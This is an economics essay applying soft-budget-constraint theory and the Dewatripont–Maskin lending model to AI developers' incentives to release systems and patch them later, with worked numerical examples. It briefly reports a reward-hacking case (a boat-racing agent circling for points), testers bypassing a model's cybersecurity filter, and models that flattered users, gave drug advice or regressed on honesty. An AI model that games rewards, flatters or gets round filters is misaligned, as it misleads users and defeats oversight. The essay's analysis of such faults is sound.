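# Soft budget constraints and ship-then-patch incentives in AI deployment

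## Releasing an AI system and correcting it later

A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can keep changing it after release. In April 2025, OpenAI had an update to its chatbot ChatGPT that scored well on tests, though some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI could restore the old version in about a day. It released the update and began to undo it four days later. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have held the update back if it had been unable to undo it.

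Economists have studied a similar question for decades. A soft budget constraint is a limit on losses that does not bind because people expect someone to cover the losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai described it in the 1970s after studying Hungarian state firms, which could lose money year after year and stay open because the state kept funding them. Kornai was interested in the effect on managers, who have little reason to watch costs or drop a bad project early if their firm cannot go bankrupt. Under a hard budget constraint, the limit binds because no one will rescue the firm.

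For an AI developer, the equivalent of a rescue is a patch, meaning any change it makes to a released system to correct its behaviour. The worry is that a developer who counts on patching will take too little care before release. Care here means everything the developer spends on specifying, testing and delaying a system before users get it.

### How a developer sets a chatbot's behaviour

Most of a chatbot's behaviour comes from training. The developer starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and teaches it to act as an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.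 The signals may measure, for example, whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. The developer has to choose the signals and how much weight to give each one, which OpenAI says is difficult because every signal has its quirks.

Two more layers sit outside the trained model. A system prompt is written instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Filters are separate programs that detect dangerous requests or answers and intervene. In Claude Fable 5, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released in June 2026, a filter that detects a forbidden topic transfers the conversation to an older, weaker model.

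These mechanisms do not eliminate misspecification, the gap between the behaviour a developer trained or instructed a system to produce and the behaviour people wanted. A reward signal only approximates what people care about, so a system can learn to score well without doing what they want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to spin in circles around the scoring targets and never finished the race.

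Writing down how a model should behave helps, but does not ensure that it behaves that way. OpenAI publishes its intentions in a document called the Model Spec, and its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives four reasons why the models on sale do not yet match it. Training lags behind changes to the document, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. Training sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident. It cannot cover every situation, and real use contains rare cases that "only show up at scale". Finally, a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave wrongly in new situations.

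Not all of these reasons support early release. Rare cases do, because no amount of extra testing would reach some of them. The lag is a matter of scheduling, and more testing might well catch accidental bad lessons, which OpenAI treats as serious bugs. The company plans for revision in any event. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec, and describes the Spec as a living document that changes as people find cases it should cover.

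### The corrections open to a developer

Because the model runs on the developer's machines, a correction reaches every user without any action on their part. A developer that publishes open weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't correct every copy this way because other people run their own. The five main ways to correct a system differ considerably in speed and in how much they repair.

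The quickest correction is to rewrite the system prompt. OpenAI did this late on the Sunday after its April 2025 release, the same day it concluded that the model was misbehaving. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, the safety report that accompanied the launch, measures the effect of a system prompt in conversations touching on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic's policy experts wrote profiles of people in such conversations, another Claude model played those people over many turns, and the company counted how often the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. It did so in 58% of conversations without the system prompt and 96% with it. The margins of error, 14 and 6 points respectively, are too small to explain the gap.

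Anthropic made these edits before launch, so they were not patches, but the same method works just as well after launch. The new instructions had less effect on one fault, in which the model agreed that self-harm was an effective way of coping, and Anthropic left it as something it might address in later training. The prompt also raised the rate at which the model refused harmless requests, across all topics, from 0.01% to 0.49%. It protects only people who use Anthropic's own app, so companies that build products on the model without it don't get that protection unless they write comparable instructions themselves, which Anthropic encourages them to do.

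A developer can change a filter almost as fast. Within two days of launching Fable 5, Anthropic altered the filter meant to stop people from using the model to build rival frontier models. But testers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, needed only a few hours to get past the cybersecurity filter on single questions. They took about two more days to extend the method to some multi-step tasks, though they could not reliably extract complete attacks. Anthropic released the model while that testing was still going on. It expected the filters to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, and its argument for release included a promise to update them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks most of the forbidden tasks at once.

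Filters also block innocent requests by mistake. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the successor released on September 1, reports fewer of these mistakes than Fable 5 made at launch. They are probably the easiest errors to correct after release, because annoyed users complain about them.

Retraining goes deeper because it changes the model's own tendencies, which Anthropic examines by running some of its self-harm tests without the system prompt. It is also slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and Fable 5.1 came twelve weeks after Fable 5. It also doesn't always fix the problem. Fable 5.1 scored 60% on the self-harm test without the system prompt and 94% with it, barely changed from Fable 5, although Anthropic's reviewers did see improvement on particular faults, such as recommending substitutes for self-harm like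 holding ice cubes.

With illegal drugs, however, Anthropic was still relying on a system prompt to make up for a fault in the model after a whole product cycle. In June its reviewers noted that the model would give specific advice on taking drugs when it judged that the user would go ahead anyway. The company tightened the prompt and said that fixing the behavior in training was a priority. In September, without the prompt, Fable 5.1 handled 94.7% of harmful single requests safely, against 96.3% for Claude Opus 5, the company's previous release, and drug questions accounted for most of the shortfall. With the prompt, the figure was 99.5%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the answers it marked as failures actively discouraged drug use. The delay could mean that the patch made a deeper repair seem less urgent, or that the fault is hard to train out.

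Rollback puts an earlier version back in service. OpenAI's rollback took around 24 hours because the company had to keep the service stable during the switch. Rollback is the only correction that is both fast and thorough for a fault introduced by an update, but it also removes the update's improvements and requires an earlier version that people still find acceptable. It cannot fix a fault present in every version.

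Last, the developer can withdraw the system, or one function of it, without a replacement. This stops the harm completely, but also the benefits. A developer may have to withdraw a system even when it has not found a fault. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic said it had to disable both models abruptly for every customer in order to comply (quoted in Willison, 2026). A developer with doubts can also refuse to release a system in the first place. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which had got worse at honesty and at asking permission, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026).

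These corrections start only after someone notices the fault, and they don't undo the effects it has already had on people. In April 2025, OpenAI took a weekend to notice a fault. One that flatters users, or that appears only in private conversations about self-harm, could take much longer to notice.

### Incomplete contracts and planned iteration

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, draw on contract theory to argue that misspecification is closer to a permanent condition than to a mistake that more care would prevent. A complete contract would specify what each side gets for every action in every possible state of the world, which real contracts never do. Their example is an order for 100 pounds of peas at $200, with no terms for what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

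Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reasons economists give for gaps in contracts with the reasons reward functions go wrong. Contracts have gaps because people cannot think of every contingency, careful drafting costs money, and courts cannot verify some terms. Similarly, reward functions go wrong because designers do not foresee every side effect, careful engineering costs money, and engineers do not know how to teach some goals. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

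One pairing in their table differs from these because the contract is left incomplete on purpose. The parties could write a fuller contract now, but they expect to know more later, so they plan to renegotiate. The table matches this "planned renegotiation" with "planned iteration on rewards", in which designers release a system with a rough specification and improve it as information comes in. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield see this as a natural choice for AI designers. They ask, but don't answer, how large the risks are of releasing a system when delay could bring better information for designing its rewards. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which works out an explicit optimisation, fairly describes their contribution as mostly a conceptual framework. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same reasoning to today's language models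 and also finds complete specification infeasible in practice.

The analogy is weaker in two ways that matter for patching. First, either party to a renegotiation can refuse a bad revision, but a developer revises its model alone and its users find out afterwards. Second, the question about delay rests on the assumption that waiting produces information. If OpenAI is right about rare cases, some of that information comes only from release, so a developer that waits may learn very little.

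Two entries in the table, "costly engineering" and "planned iteration", both leave a gap in the specification that the developer fills later, and they look the same from outside. A company that cut its testing short to save money can sincerely describe what it did as iteration.

### When fixing later becomes an excuse

Four terms from economics help to separate the two. *Ex ante* means before the choice, and *ex post* means after it, when the costs are sunk and the faults are known. A couple renovating their kitchen can compare builders and walk away ex ante. Once the old sink is in a skip and the builder asks for more money, paying is usually the sensible choice ex post. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a cyclist with theft insurance stops using the heavy lock. A commitment is an arrangement that makes someone keep a promise even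 when they would later prefer not to, such as handing the host their car keys at the start of a party.

Kornai's firms had trouble at each of these points. The state might have liked to announce in advance that it would let loss-making firms close. But closures meant lost jobs and output, so when firms failed, the state paid to keep them open. Managers knew it would pay because it had no way to commit itself. The economists Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin later turned this sequence into a formal model of lending.

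Patching follows the same order of events as refinancing. Once a faulty system is in use, correcting it is better for nearly everyone than leaving it alone, so a threat never to patch would be neither credible nor desirable. A lender could conceivably refuse to refinance a bad project, but nobody wants a developer to leave a broken model running to discourage careless releases. Moral hazard arises because the developer pays for the patch while users bear much of the harm before it arrives, and because outsiders can rarely see how much testing the developer did.

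But even a developer that bore all of that harm itself would test less if patches were cheap. When repairs cost little and real use reveals faults that no laboratory would find, shipping sooner and fixing later can be the right plan, for the same reason that parties to a contract leave room to renegotiate. Less care before release therefore doesn't prove that the developer took too little care. The suspicious cases are those in which the developer left users to discover faults because a patch was available, though it could have found them at reasonable cost and would have looked for them if it had been the one to suffer them.

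## The soft budget constraint and the Dewatripont–Maskin model

For a long time, most explanations of the rescues that Kornai described were political. A government may keep a loss-making factory open, for example, because its workers vote. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit can also rescue failing projects. In their model, the lender rescues projects it would not have funded had it known they were bad, and people with bad projects apply for funding because they expect to be rescued.

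### How the lending model works

An entrepreneur and a bank sign a loan contract in period 0. The project runs in period 1 and, if necessary, period 2. Each period of work uses one unit of capital, say a million dollars.

A good project finishes after one period and returns more than one unit. A poor project needs two periods, pays nothing until it is complete, and then returns less than the two units it cost. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has when she applies. The bank knows only what share of entrepreneurs have good projects, and it cannot recognise a poor one until it has committed the first unit.

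The entrepreneur has no money of her own, and the bank has enough bargaining power to take all of the project's measurable return. Her reward is whatever the bank cannot see or seize, such as perks, experience or a better reputation. Dewatripont and Maskin focus on the case where an entrepreneur with a poor project gains if she completes it but loses if the bank stops it halfway, perhaps because she worked hard to set it up. She therefore won't apply for funding if she believes the bank will stop the project.

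Whether the entrepreneur should believe the bank's threat to stop funding depends on what the bank will want at the end of period 1. By then the first unit is spent. The bank can stop and recover nothing, or it can lend a second unit and collect the value of the finished project. It will therefore lend if that value exceeds one unit, although the whole project costs two. If the value lies between one and two, the bank will complete a project that should never have begun. It could promise at the start to refuse the second loan, but once the first unit is spent, both sides would prefer to drop the promise.

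A completed poor project returns either a fixed sum, R̄, or nothing. The bank can raise the probability a of getting R̄ by monitoring the project in period 1, at a cost ψ(a) that rises ever more steeply as a approaches 1. Dewatripont and Maskin write Π∗ for the bank's maximum expected return from a completed poor project, after subtracting the cost of monitoring but not the capital it lent.

Dewatripont and Maskin then split the capital between two banks with one unit each. The first bank pays for period 1 and monitors the project, which uses up its capital. If the project turns out to be poor, the second bank has to supply the other unit in exchange for a share of the return. The first bank now keeps only part of the return from its monitoring, so it monitors less. The second bank cannot observe the monitoring, but it can infer that there was less of it. The expected value of the completed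 project falls to Π∗∗.

Proposition 1 in the paper compares these two values with one, the price of the second unit of capital. If Π∗ is below one, refinancing is unprofitable with either one bank or two, and poor entrepreneurs do not apply. If Π∗∗ is above one, refinancing is profitable even with two banks, and poor entrepreneurs apply in both cases. The number of banks affects which projects are financed only when Π∗ > 1 > Π∗∗. A single bank then finances both good and poor projects and refinances the poor ones, while two banks finance only the good ones. Financing only good projects is efficient because, by assumption, a poor project costs more than it is worth, even counting the entrepreneur's private gain.

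### The model with numbers

Suppose that a completed poor project returns either 2 units or nothing, and that monitoring costs ψ(a) = 0.5(−ln(1−a) − a), where a is the probability that the project returns 2. A single bank raises a until the marginal cost of monitoring, 0.5a/(1−a), equals the marginal return of 2, so it chooses a∗ = 0.8. The project then returns 1.6 on average, monitoring costs about 0.405, and Π∗ is about 1.195.

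Refinancing costs one unit, so the bank gains 0.195 by going ahead. Over both periods the project loses 0.805, but stopping it would have lost one unit.

With two banks, the project is not refinanced. Suppose the second bank expects the first to monitor at 0.8. To get its unit back on average, it must ask for 1/0.8 = 1.25 of the 2 units that a success would bring. That leaves the first bank 0.75 per success, so it chooses to monitor at only 0.6. Anticipating this, the second bank asks for 1.67, and the first bank's best choice drops to 0.4. The second bank would then need 2.5 units, which is more than a success returns. No positive level of monitoring lets the second bank break even, so Π∗∗ = 0.

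Let a good project return R_g = 1.5. A poor entrepreneur's private benefit is −0.1 if the bank stops her project and 0.2 if she completes it. The payoffs are then as follows, and the second bank breaks even in every case.

| Project | Poor entrepreneur | Single bank | First of two banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, finished in one period | – | R_g − 1 = 0.5 | R_g − 1 = 0.5 |
| Poor, stopped after one period | −0.1 | −1 | −1 |
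| Poor, refinanced and finished | 0.2 | Π∗ − 2 = −0.805 | Π∗∗ − 2 = −2, so it does not happen |

An entrepreneur with a poor project gains 0.2 by applying to a single bank. With two banks she would lose 0.1, so she doesn't apply. If 70% of entrepreneurs have good projects, the single bank earns 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.805, or about 0.109 per entrepreneur. With two banks, the constraint is hard and they earn 0.35 per entrepreneur, all from good projects. A soft constraint can also hurt entrepreneurs with good projects, because if fewer than about 62% of projects were good, a single bank would lose money on average and stop lending to anyone.

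The two banks can maintain a hard budget constraint because the first has run out of money, not because of a promise. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that this depends on how much a bank still has available to lend, which may have little to do with its total size. A state that can print money always has enough for a rescue. An AI developer that runs its model on its own machines is in a similar position, since it always has the means to correct the model.

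The model relies on two assumptions that might not hold for a real lender. One is that the lender can't build a reputation for refusing rescues. A bank that expects to lend for decades could refuse a few, take the losses and permanently deter applicants with poor projects. Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, concedes that models of this kind assume that reputation fails, without explaining why. This gap is serious when the model is applied to software and AI companies, which release one product after another to much the same customers.

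The other is that the bank could pay poor entrepreneurs to go away before it spends anything. In the example, a fee slightly above 0.2 would persuade a poor entrepreneur to give up the funding and would save the bank 0.805. Good entrepreneurs would refuse the fee if their projects were worth more to them. Dewatripont and Maskin rule this out in a footnote by adding a third type of project, so bad that no one would refinance it, whose owner gains from even one period of funding. The bank usually detects these projects before spending the money, but offering a fee would reward their owners for applying.

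### When unseen effort decides the outcome

In the main version of the model, a project is good or poor from the start, and the softness of the constraint affects only who applies. This does not fit AI developers well, because they can make a system better or worse by deciding how much to test it. Dewatripont and Maskin briefly describe a closer variant, in which the length of the project depends on effort that the bank cannot observe. They describe it only in words, but the example extends to it easily.

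Suppose that effort lowers the entrepreneur's payoff by 0.15 and guarantees that the project finishes in one period, and that a finished project is worth 0.2 to her whether it took one period or two. With a single bank, she gets 0.05 if she makes the effort and 0.2 if she skips it and waits for the second loan, so she skips it. With two banks, skipping the effort would end the project and leave her with a loss of 0.1, so she makes the effort.

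The single bank could also pay her to finish early. The bonus would have to be at least 0.15, which is well worth paying on a project that returns 1.5. On a project that returned only 1.1, the bonus would be larger than the profit, and the bank would do better not to lend. Two banks don't need to pay a bonus because the threat of termination is enough to induce the effort.

In AI deployment, the entrepreneur's effort corresponds to care before release, and the second loan corresponds to the patch. Unlike the entrepreneur, a developer pays for its own rescue, so the argument is strongest for faults that are cheap to patch but harm users badly before the patch, and weakest for faults that mostly embarrass the company.

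### What a hard constraint costs

In the last part of their paper, Dewatripont and Maskin show that hard lending has a drawback. They add a third kind of project, which takes two periods and is very profitable. Only good entrepreneurs can choose it, and at the end of period 1 a bank cannot tell it from a poor project. A bank that can't refinance poor projects can't refinance these either.

Suppose the slow, profitable project returns 3.5 on its two units of capital and the other numbers are unchanged. If every bank is small, good entrepreneurs foresee that nobody will fund a second period, so they choose the quick project, and the average profit is 0.35 per entrepreneur. If the banks are large and good entrepreneurs choose the slow project, the banks also fund poor projects to completion, and they monitor less closely because most of the unfinished projects don't need it. The average profit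 is still higher, at about 0.656.

Either situation can persist once it exists. A large bank that opened among small ones would attract every entrepreneur with a poor project but only its share of those with good ones, so it would lose money even if nearly all the projects were good. The economy can therefore be stuck with quick, modest projects even when nearly every entrepreneur would have used long-term finance well. Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why American and British firms seemed more short-termist than German and Japanese ones, though they call the model highly stylised.

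The advantage of soft lending depends heavily on how profitable the slow projects are. If they returned 3 units, soft lending would average only about 0.306, and the hard arrangement would be better.

An AI system whose remaining faults show up only in use is much like the slow, profitable project, because it is unfinished at launch but worth finishing. A careless release is also unfinished at launch and can look the same from outside. A rule that somehow prevented companies from correcting systems after release would deter both. Whether the rule would do more good than harm depends on how common each kind of release is and how valuable the careful ones are, and the lending model doesn't determine either.

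A hard budget constraint can also make people too careful. Besfamille and Lockwood (2004), in *Are Hard Budget Constraints for Sub-National Governments Always Efficient?*, model a local government that can make a costly effort to keep an investment from failing. If the centre won't help after a failure, the local government may be so keen to avoid one that it gives up investments that would have benefited society. In the journal version, *Bailouts in federations*, they describe this as the opposite of the inefficiency that a soft constraint produces, which is too little effort and too much investment.

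### Why rescuers pay

The bank in the model refinances a project to recover some of its money. Kornai, Maskin and Gérard Roland (2003), in their survey *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint*, treat this as one of several motives. A government, for example, may want to prevent unemployment. Maskin adds that a commitment to full employment and equality may have obliged the socialist states of Eastern Europe to prop up failing firms, although he looks for an explanation that does not rest on ideology.

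Dewatripont and Maskin show that the budget constraint becomes softer when a bank counts the entrepreneur's private benefit as well as its own profit. Suppose a completed poor project is worth 0.9 to the bank and 0.2 to the entrepreneur, and completing it takes one more unit of funding. A profit-seeking bank would refuse, but a bank that counted both benefits would value completion at 1.1 and provide the funding. Entrepreneurs with poor projects would then apply because the bank cared about them. By the same reasoning, a developer that cares about its users will fix a faulty system sooner, which is good for them, but its staff will also be surer in advance that the fix will come.

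Some firms can exploit this concern. Maskin reviews a model by the economist Ilya Segal in which a monopolist could make an investment that would lower its costs. Suppose the firm would earn 1 with the investment and lose 2 without it, and society gains 10 from its staying in business even at a loss. The government would pay up to 10 to keep it running. If the firm can bargain for half of that, it ends up with 3 (a subsidy of 5 minus its loss of 2) by not investing, compared with 1 by investing. Competition removes this incentive, because a firm that is one of many cannot count on getting the subsidy.

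The outcome also depends on who decides on the rescue. In a model by Li, which Maskin also reviews, refinancing goes ahead if either the bank or the entrepreneur wants it. In the earlier example of the poor project worth 0.9, the bank would lose 0.1 by refinancing, but the entrepreneur would lose 0.3 if the project stopped. The bank would have to pay her 0.3 to accept closure, so it is cheaper to refinance. The constraint is therefore soft even though refinancing loses the bank money. AI developers are an extreme case, because the company that took too little care usually also decides whether to patch, roll back or withdraw the system.

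Another motive for a rescue is the fear that a failure will spread. Kortelainen and Lapointe (2019), in *Inefficiencies in the Financing of Finnish County Governments*, illustrate this with a fire company that asks households to pay a membership fee. The company may say that it will put out fires only for members, but households don't believe it and don't pay, because a fire in a non-member's house could spread to the neighbours and firefighters don't want to let people die.

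This is the usual explanation for bailouts of cities and regions, but the evidence for it is weaker than one might expect. In *Subnational Government Bailouts in OECD Countries*, von Hagen, Bordignon and colleagues studied cases in Australia, Germany, Italy and Sweden and found little sign that central governments stepped in because a region was too big to fail. Political favouritism played some part in most cases. Four cases are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that a rescuer's main reason may differ from the one it gives.

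### Rescue and insurance

People with fire insurance also expect someone else to pay for their losses, but we don't usually call this a soft budget constraint because the two sides agreed on the terms beforehand. An insurer collects a premium, states which losses it will cover, and can charge more or refuse cover to people who take greater risks, such as storing petrol at home. When it pays out, it is keeping a commitment it wanted to make. A rescuer gets no premium, sets no terms, and would have preferred to commit in advance not to pay.

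Insurance also causes moral hazard, but an insurer can limit it because it negotiates before the loss, while a rescuer usually negotiates after the crisis has begun. The distinction between insurance and rescue can blur in practice. Kortelainen and Lapointe note that a central government with a soft budget constraint implicitly insures its regions against a fiscal crisis, and that a firmer commitment to refuse help leaves less room to share such risks. Regions face some of these risks through no fault of their own.

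Dutch law entitles local governments that cannot balance their books to a bailout (Allers and Merkus 2013, *Soft budget constraint but no moral hazard?*). On the simplest reading of the theory, these governments should be running up debts. But Allers and Merkus report that few apply for a bailout and that those that do receive modest sums, which they call a puzzle. The Dutch case shows that a guaranteed rescue is not enough to produce careless behaviour, and the terms of the rescue may matter more than its likelihood.

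Kortelainen and Lapointe conclude from the Finnish case that a government that can't credibly refuse to help should decide in advance what conditions the recipient must accept, such as compulsory savings or direct supervision. Sweden did something similar when it gave grants to 36 troubled municipalities on condition that they first made efforts to improve their finances. *Assist or desist?* (Dietrichson and Ellegård, 2015) examines that case.

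An AI developer could make a similar arrangement with its customers by promising specified corrections within a set time and compensating them for delays. Patches issued without such terms are closer to a rescue, although the developer itself is the rescuer.

### A test on Swedish local governments

The theory is hard to test because it is about expectations. The researcher needs to know whether a town expected help when it decided how much to borrow. Kortelainen and Lapointe stress that a bailout does not prove that the constraint was soft, because a careful town can have bad luck. The absence of bailouts does not prove that it was hard, either.

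Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, got around this problem using data from Sweden. Local governments there could apply for extra money to cover their deficits, and the central government had discretion over who received it. It made 1,408 of these transfers from 1979 to 1992, enough to compare local governments that had different reasons to expect one. A local government that went from a hard to a soft constraint increased its debt by more than 20% on average, an increase equal to about 3.5% of its residents' total personal income.

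Pettersson-Lidbom inferred local politicians' expectations of rescue from how often the central government had helped neighbouring municipalities, reasoning that a town that sees its neighbours rescued will think its own chances are good. The record of help to neighbours serves as an instrumental variable, a measurable factor that shifts the thing of interest (here, the expectation of rescue) and affects the outcome only through it.

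The method depends on that last condition, which may fail because neighbouring towns have a lot in common. If a large employer in the area closes, one town may get a grant while the next one borrows to cover lost tax revenue, without any change in what it expects from Stockholm. The researcher would then see debt rise alongside the neighbour's rescue and wrongly attribute it to expectations, when the closure caused both. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but can't rule it out.

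In an earlier version of the research, the estimated effect of bailout expectations on debt depended on the choice of instrument. *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints* (Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg, 2003) studied 286 local governments and 1,697 bailouts between 1974 and 1992. It used both a town's own past rescues and those of its neighbours to predict the town's expectations, assuming that towns make no systematic mistakes about their chances of a bailout. Using a town's own past rescues, it found that certainty of a bailout raised debt by 6 to 10% compared with no chance of one. Using the neighbours' rescues, it found an effect roughly four times as large.

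If both instruments measured the same expectation without bias, the two estimates should be closer. Bad luck shared by neighbouring towns could have pushed the neighbour estimate up. The other estimate may be too low, since a town that has just received a grant has less need to borrow. Or perhaps towns learn more from their neighbours' treatment than from their own. In both versions, expecting rescue increases debt, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the single figure of 20% suggests.

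That figure is also for a jump from no chance of rescue to certain rescue, which few towns experience. If the effect is proportional, a town that raised its estimate of its chances from 30% to 40% would borrow only about 2% more. And debt is an imperfect measure of carelessness, because some of the extra borrowing may have paid for worthwhile things that a hard constraint would have prevented.

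## How the option to patch changes care before release

The theory of soft budget constraints applies only when one party takes too little care and a different party covers some of the loss. The Swedish towns got grants from the national government, and the factories Kornai studied got theirs from the state. An AI developer that patches its own chatbot pays for the repair, so on a strict reading it has no soft budget constraint.

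Researchers have done little to identify those parties in AI. *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints* (2025) reviews the theory, but the applications it lists come from public finance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield brought planned renegotiation into the design of AI rewards but did not model how much a developer tests. The nearest published work, Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), is about a different kind of rescue. It considers whether governments would bail out AI developers after a disaster. Nobody seems to have applied the Dewatripont–Maskin model to patching, so its application here is an inference.

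A patch is readily comparable to a second loan in its timing, since both come after the costs are sunk. The analogy also involves treating someone as the bank.

### Possible rescuers

The best candidate for the funder in a soft budget constraint is an AI company's own leadership. A product team asks its leaders for money and permission to launch, and knows better than they do how thoroughly it tested. If a fault appears after launch, the leaders will usually find it cheaper to fund a fix than to drop the product. A team that expects this has less reason to test, and its members keep the personal rewards of launching. Dewatripont and Maskin describe the entrepreneur as a project manager. They also doubt, in a footnote, that the threat of legal punishment would deter someone with a poor project if the project can't be finished without them. In the same way, a company that needs a team to repair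 its own model will find it hard to sack that team.

However, leaders have tools that the bank lacks. They can ask to see the test results, give another department a veto over the launch, and remember who shipped what. They may also have told the team to hurry, in which case they share responsibility for the result.

Users fit the lender's role less well. They bear the harm between release and repair, and by staying they let the developer carry on, which is a little like making a second loan. They might have liked to commit in advance to leaving if the product proved faulty, but once their work depends on it, leaving is worse for them than waiting. However, users don't fund the repair, and many don't know they are taking a risk. Economists would more naturally call this harm an externality, because the developer's decision imposes it on others.

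A developer bears some of the cost of an unsafe model through the prices it can charge. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, only the agency's reputation suffers. The supplier still gains from making the language model safer, because a safer one is worth more to the agencies and the supplier bargains with each of them over the fee. But it may spend too little on safety because it captures only part of the extra value. In Tsoy's analysis, the supplier chooses its safety spending once, at the start, and never patches. The analysis covers everyday errors, not catastrophes.

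In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), households pay less for a product that they expect to harm them, so the developer bears that harm through a lower price. The price does not fall for harm that customers fail to foresee, or for harm to outsiders, such as victims of fraud that the system makes easier.

The state is the closest match to Kornai's original rescuer. Trout uses the term charity hazard for the carelessness that comes from expecting public help. Charity hazard requires a potential disaster big enough to force an emergency response and an industry that the government thinks it cannot do without. Trout considers the first condition met until experts can rule out dangers such as AI-assisted biological weapons, and the second increasingly likely to be met. Besides a cheque to a bankrupt company, the help could be emergency containment,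 relief for victims or favourable government contracts. Trout finds that such charity was probably quite limited after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but the companies responsible still relied on the government's emergency services.

American officials say they won't rescue AI companies. In November 2025 an interviewer asked OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, if she meant federal support for investment in chips. She replied "Exactly" but later retracted the wording, Gizmodo reported. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, then ruled out a bailout, writing in a post reproduced by Dataconomy that "If one fails, others will take its place". In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, refused to give AI companies a "liability shield", according to *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026).

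In the lending model, what the government will want after a disaster matters more than such statements. Sacks's reason is more convincing than his promise, because a government has little cause to save one of five similar companies. That reason would not hold if all five got into trouble together. The government would also have more reason to step in if it owned part of them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has reportedly suggested that leading AI companies give the United States a 5% stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*).

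A guarantee agreed in advance would be closer to insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points to American nuclear power, where insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry collectively covers about the next $13 billion, and the government comes last. A state that commits beforehand can impose security requirements or charge premiums in return. But neither kind of help has much to do with ordinary patching, because the state doesn't fund the patch or decide whether to make it, and most faults are far too small for it to step in.

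The remaining case is a developer that repairs its own product at its own expense. If it also bears all the harm, it is both the entrepreneur and the bank, and the lending problem disappears. In the earlier numerical example, the entrepreneur gained 0.2 from a poor project on which the bank lost 0.805. A single party in both roles would lose 0.605, so it would never start the project. When a developer pays for its own repairs, any problem with patching must therefore come from harm it does not bear or from its own mistakes about the future.

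### A small model of release

Suppose a developer spends c on care before release. The chance that the released system has a serious flaw is e^(−c), so spending 1 leaves a 37% chance, spending 2 leaves 14%, and spending 3 leaves 5%. If the system has the flaw, the developer loses L. Its expected cost is c + Le^(−c), which is lowest when Le^(−c) = 1. The developer therefore chooses c = ln L, and the chance of a flaw is 1/L.

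The example below uses invented numbers to show how the effects differ. An uncorrected flaw does 20 units of harm, and a patch costs the developer 1. The total cost includes care, repair and harm, whoever bears them.

| Situation | L, as the developer expects it | Care | Chance of a flaw | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, developer bears all the harm | 20 | 3.00 | 5% | 4.00 |
| Patch stops harm at 4, developer bears all of it | 5 | 1.61 | 20% | 2.61 |
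| Patch stops harm at 4, developer bears a quarter | 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 3.19 |
| Developer expects harm of 4 but it reaches 12, and bears a quarter | 2 | 0.69 | 50% | 7.19 |
| No patch, developer bears a quarter | 5 | 1.61 | 20% | 5.61 |

### Efficient substitution

When a developer that bears all the harm can patch after release, it becomes four times as likely to release a flaw, and this is an improvement. The chance of a flaw rises from 5% to 20%, but the loss from a flaw falls from 20 to 5, so the expected loss stays at 1. The developer saves 1.39 in total, all of it from spending less on care. Keeping the old level of care would waste money, at a total cost of about 3.25.

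Real releases can do better than this, because use reveals faults. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) reports Jiang and colleagues' finding that if a software company keeps testing after release, it can reasonably launch earlier and can have fewer failures over the product's lifetime, even though more bugs remain at launch. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Altman making a similar argument about AI's long-term risks, that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn".

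A developer can learn about a system's harms from a small release. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, releasing a system to μ users reveals its harms with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of users that would make learning certain. If κ is a million and α is 0.5, a trial with 10,000 users reveals the harms 10% of the time. If α is 0.1, it reveals them 63% of the time. How far a trial can justify a full launch depends on how soon the harm shows up in a small group, which probably varies a lot between, say, rude answers and a slow effect on people's mental health.

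### Harm that falls on others

When the developer bears only a quarter of the harm, it expects to lose 2 from a flaw that costs 5 in total. It spends 0.69 on care instead of 1.61, and half its releases have the flaw. The total cost rises from 2.61 to 3.19.

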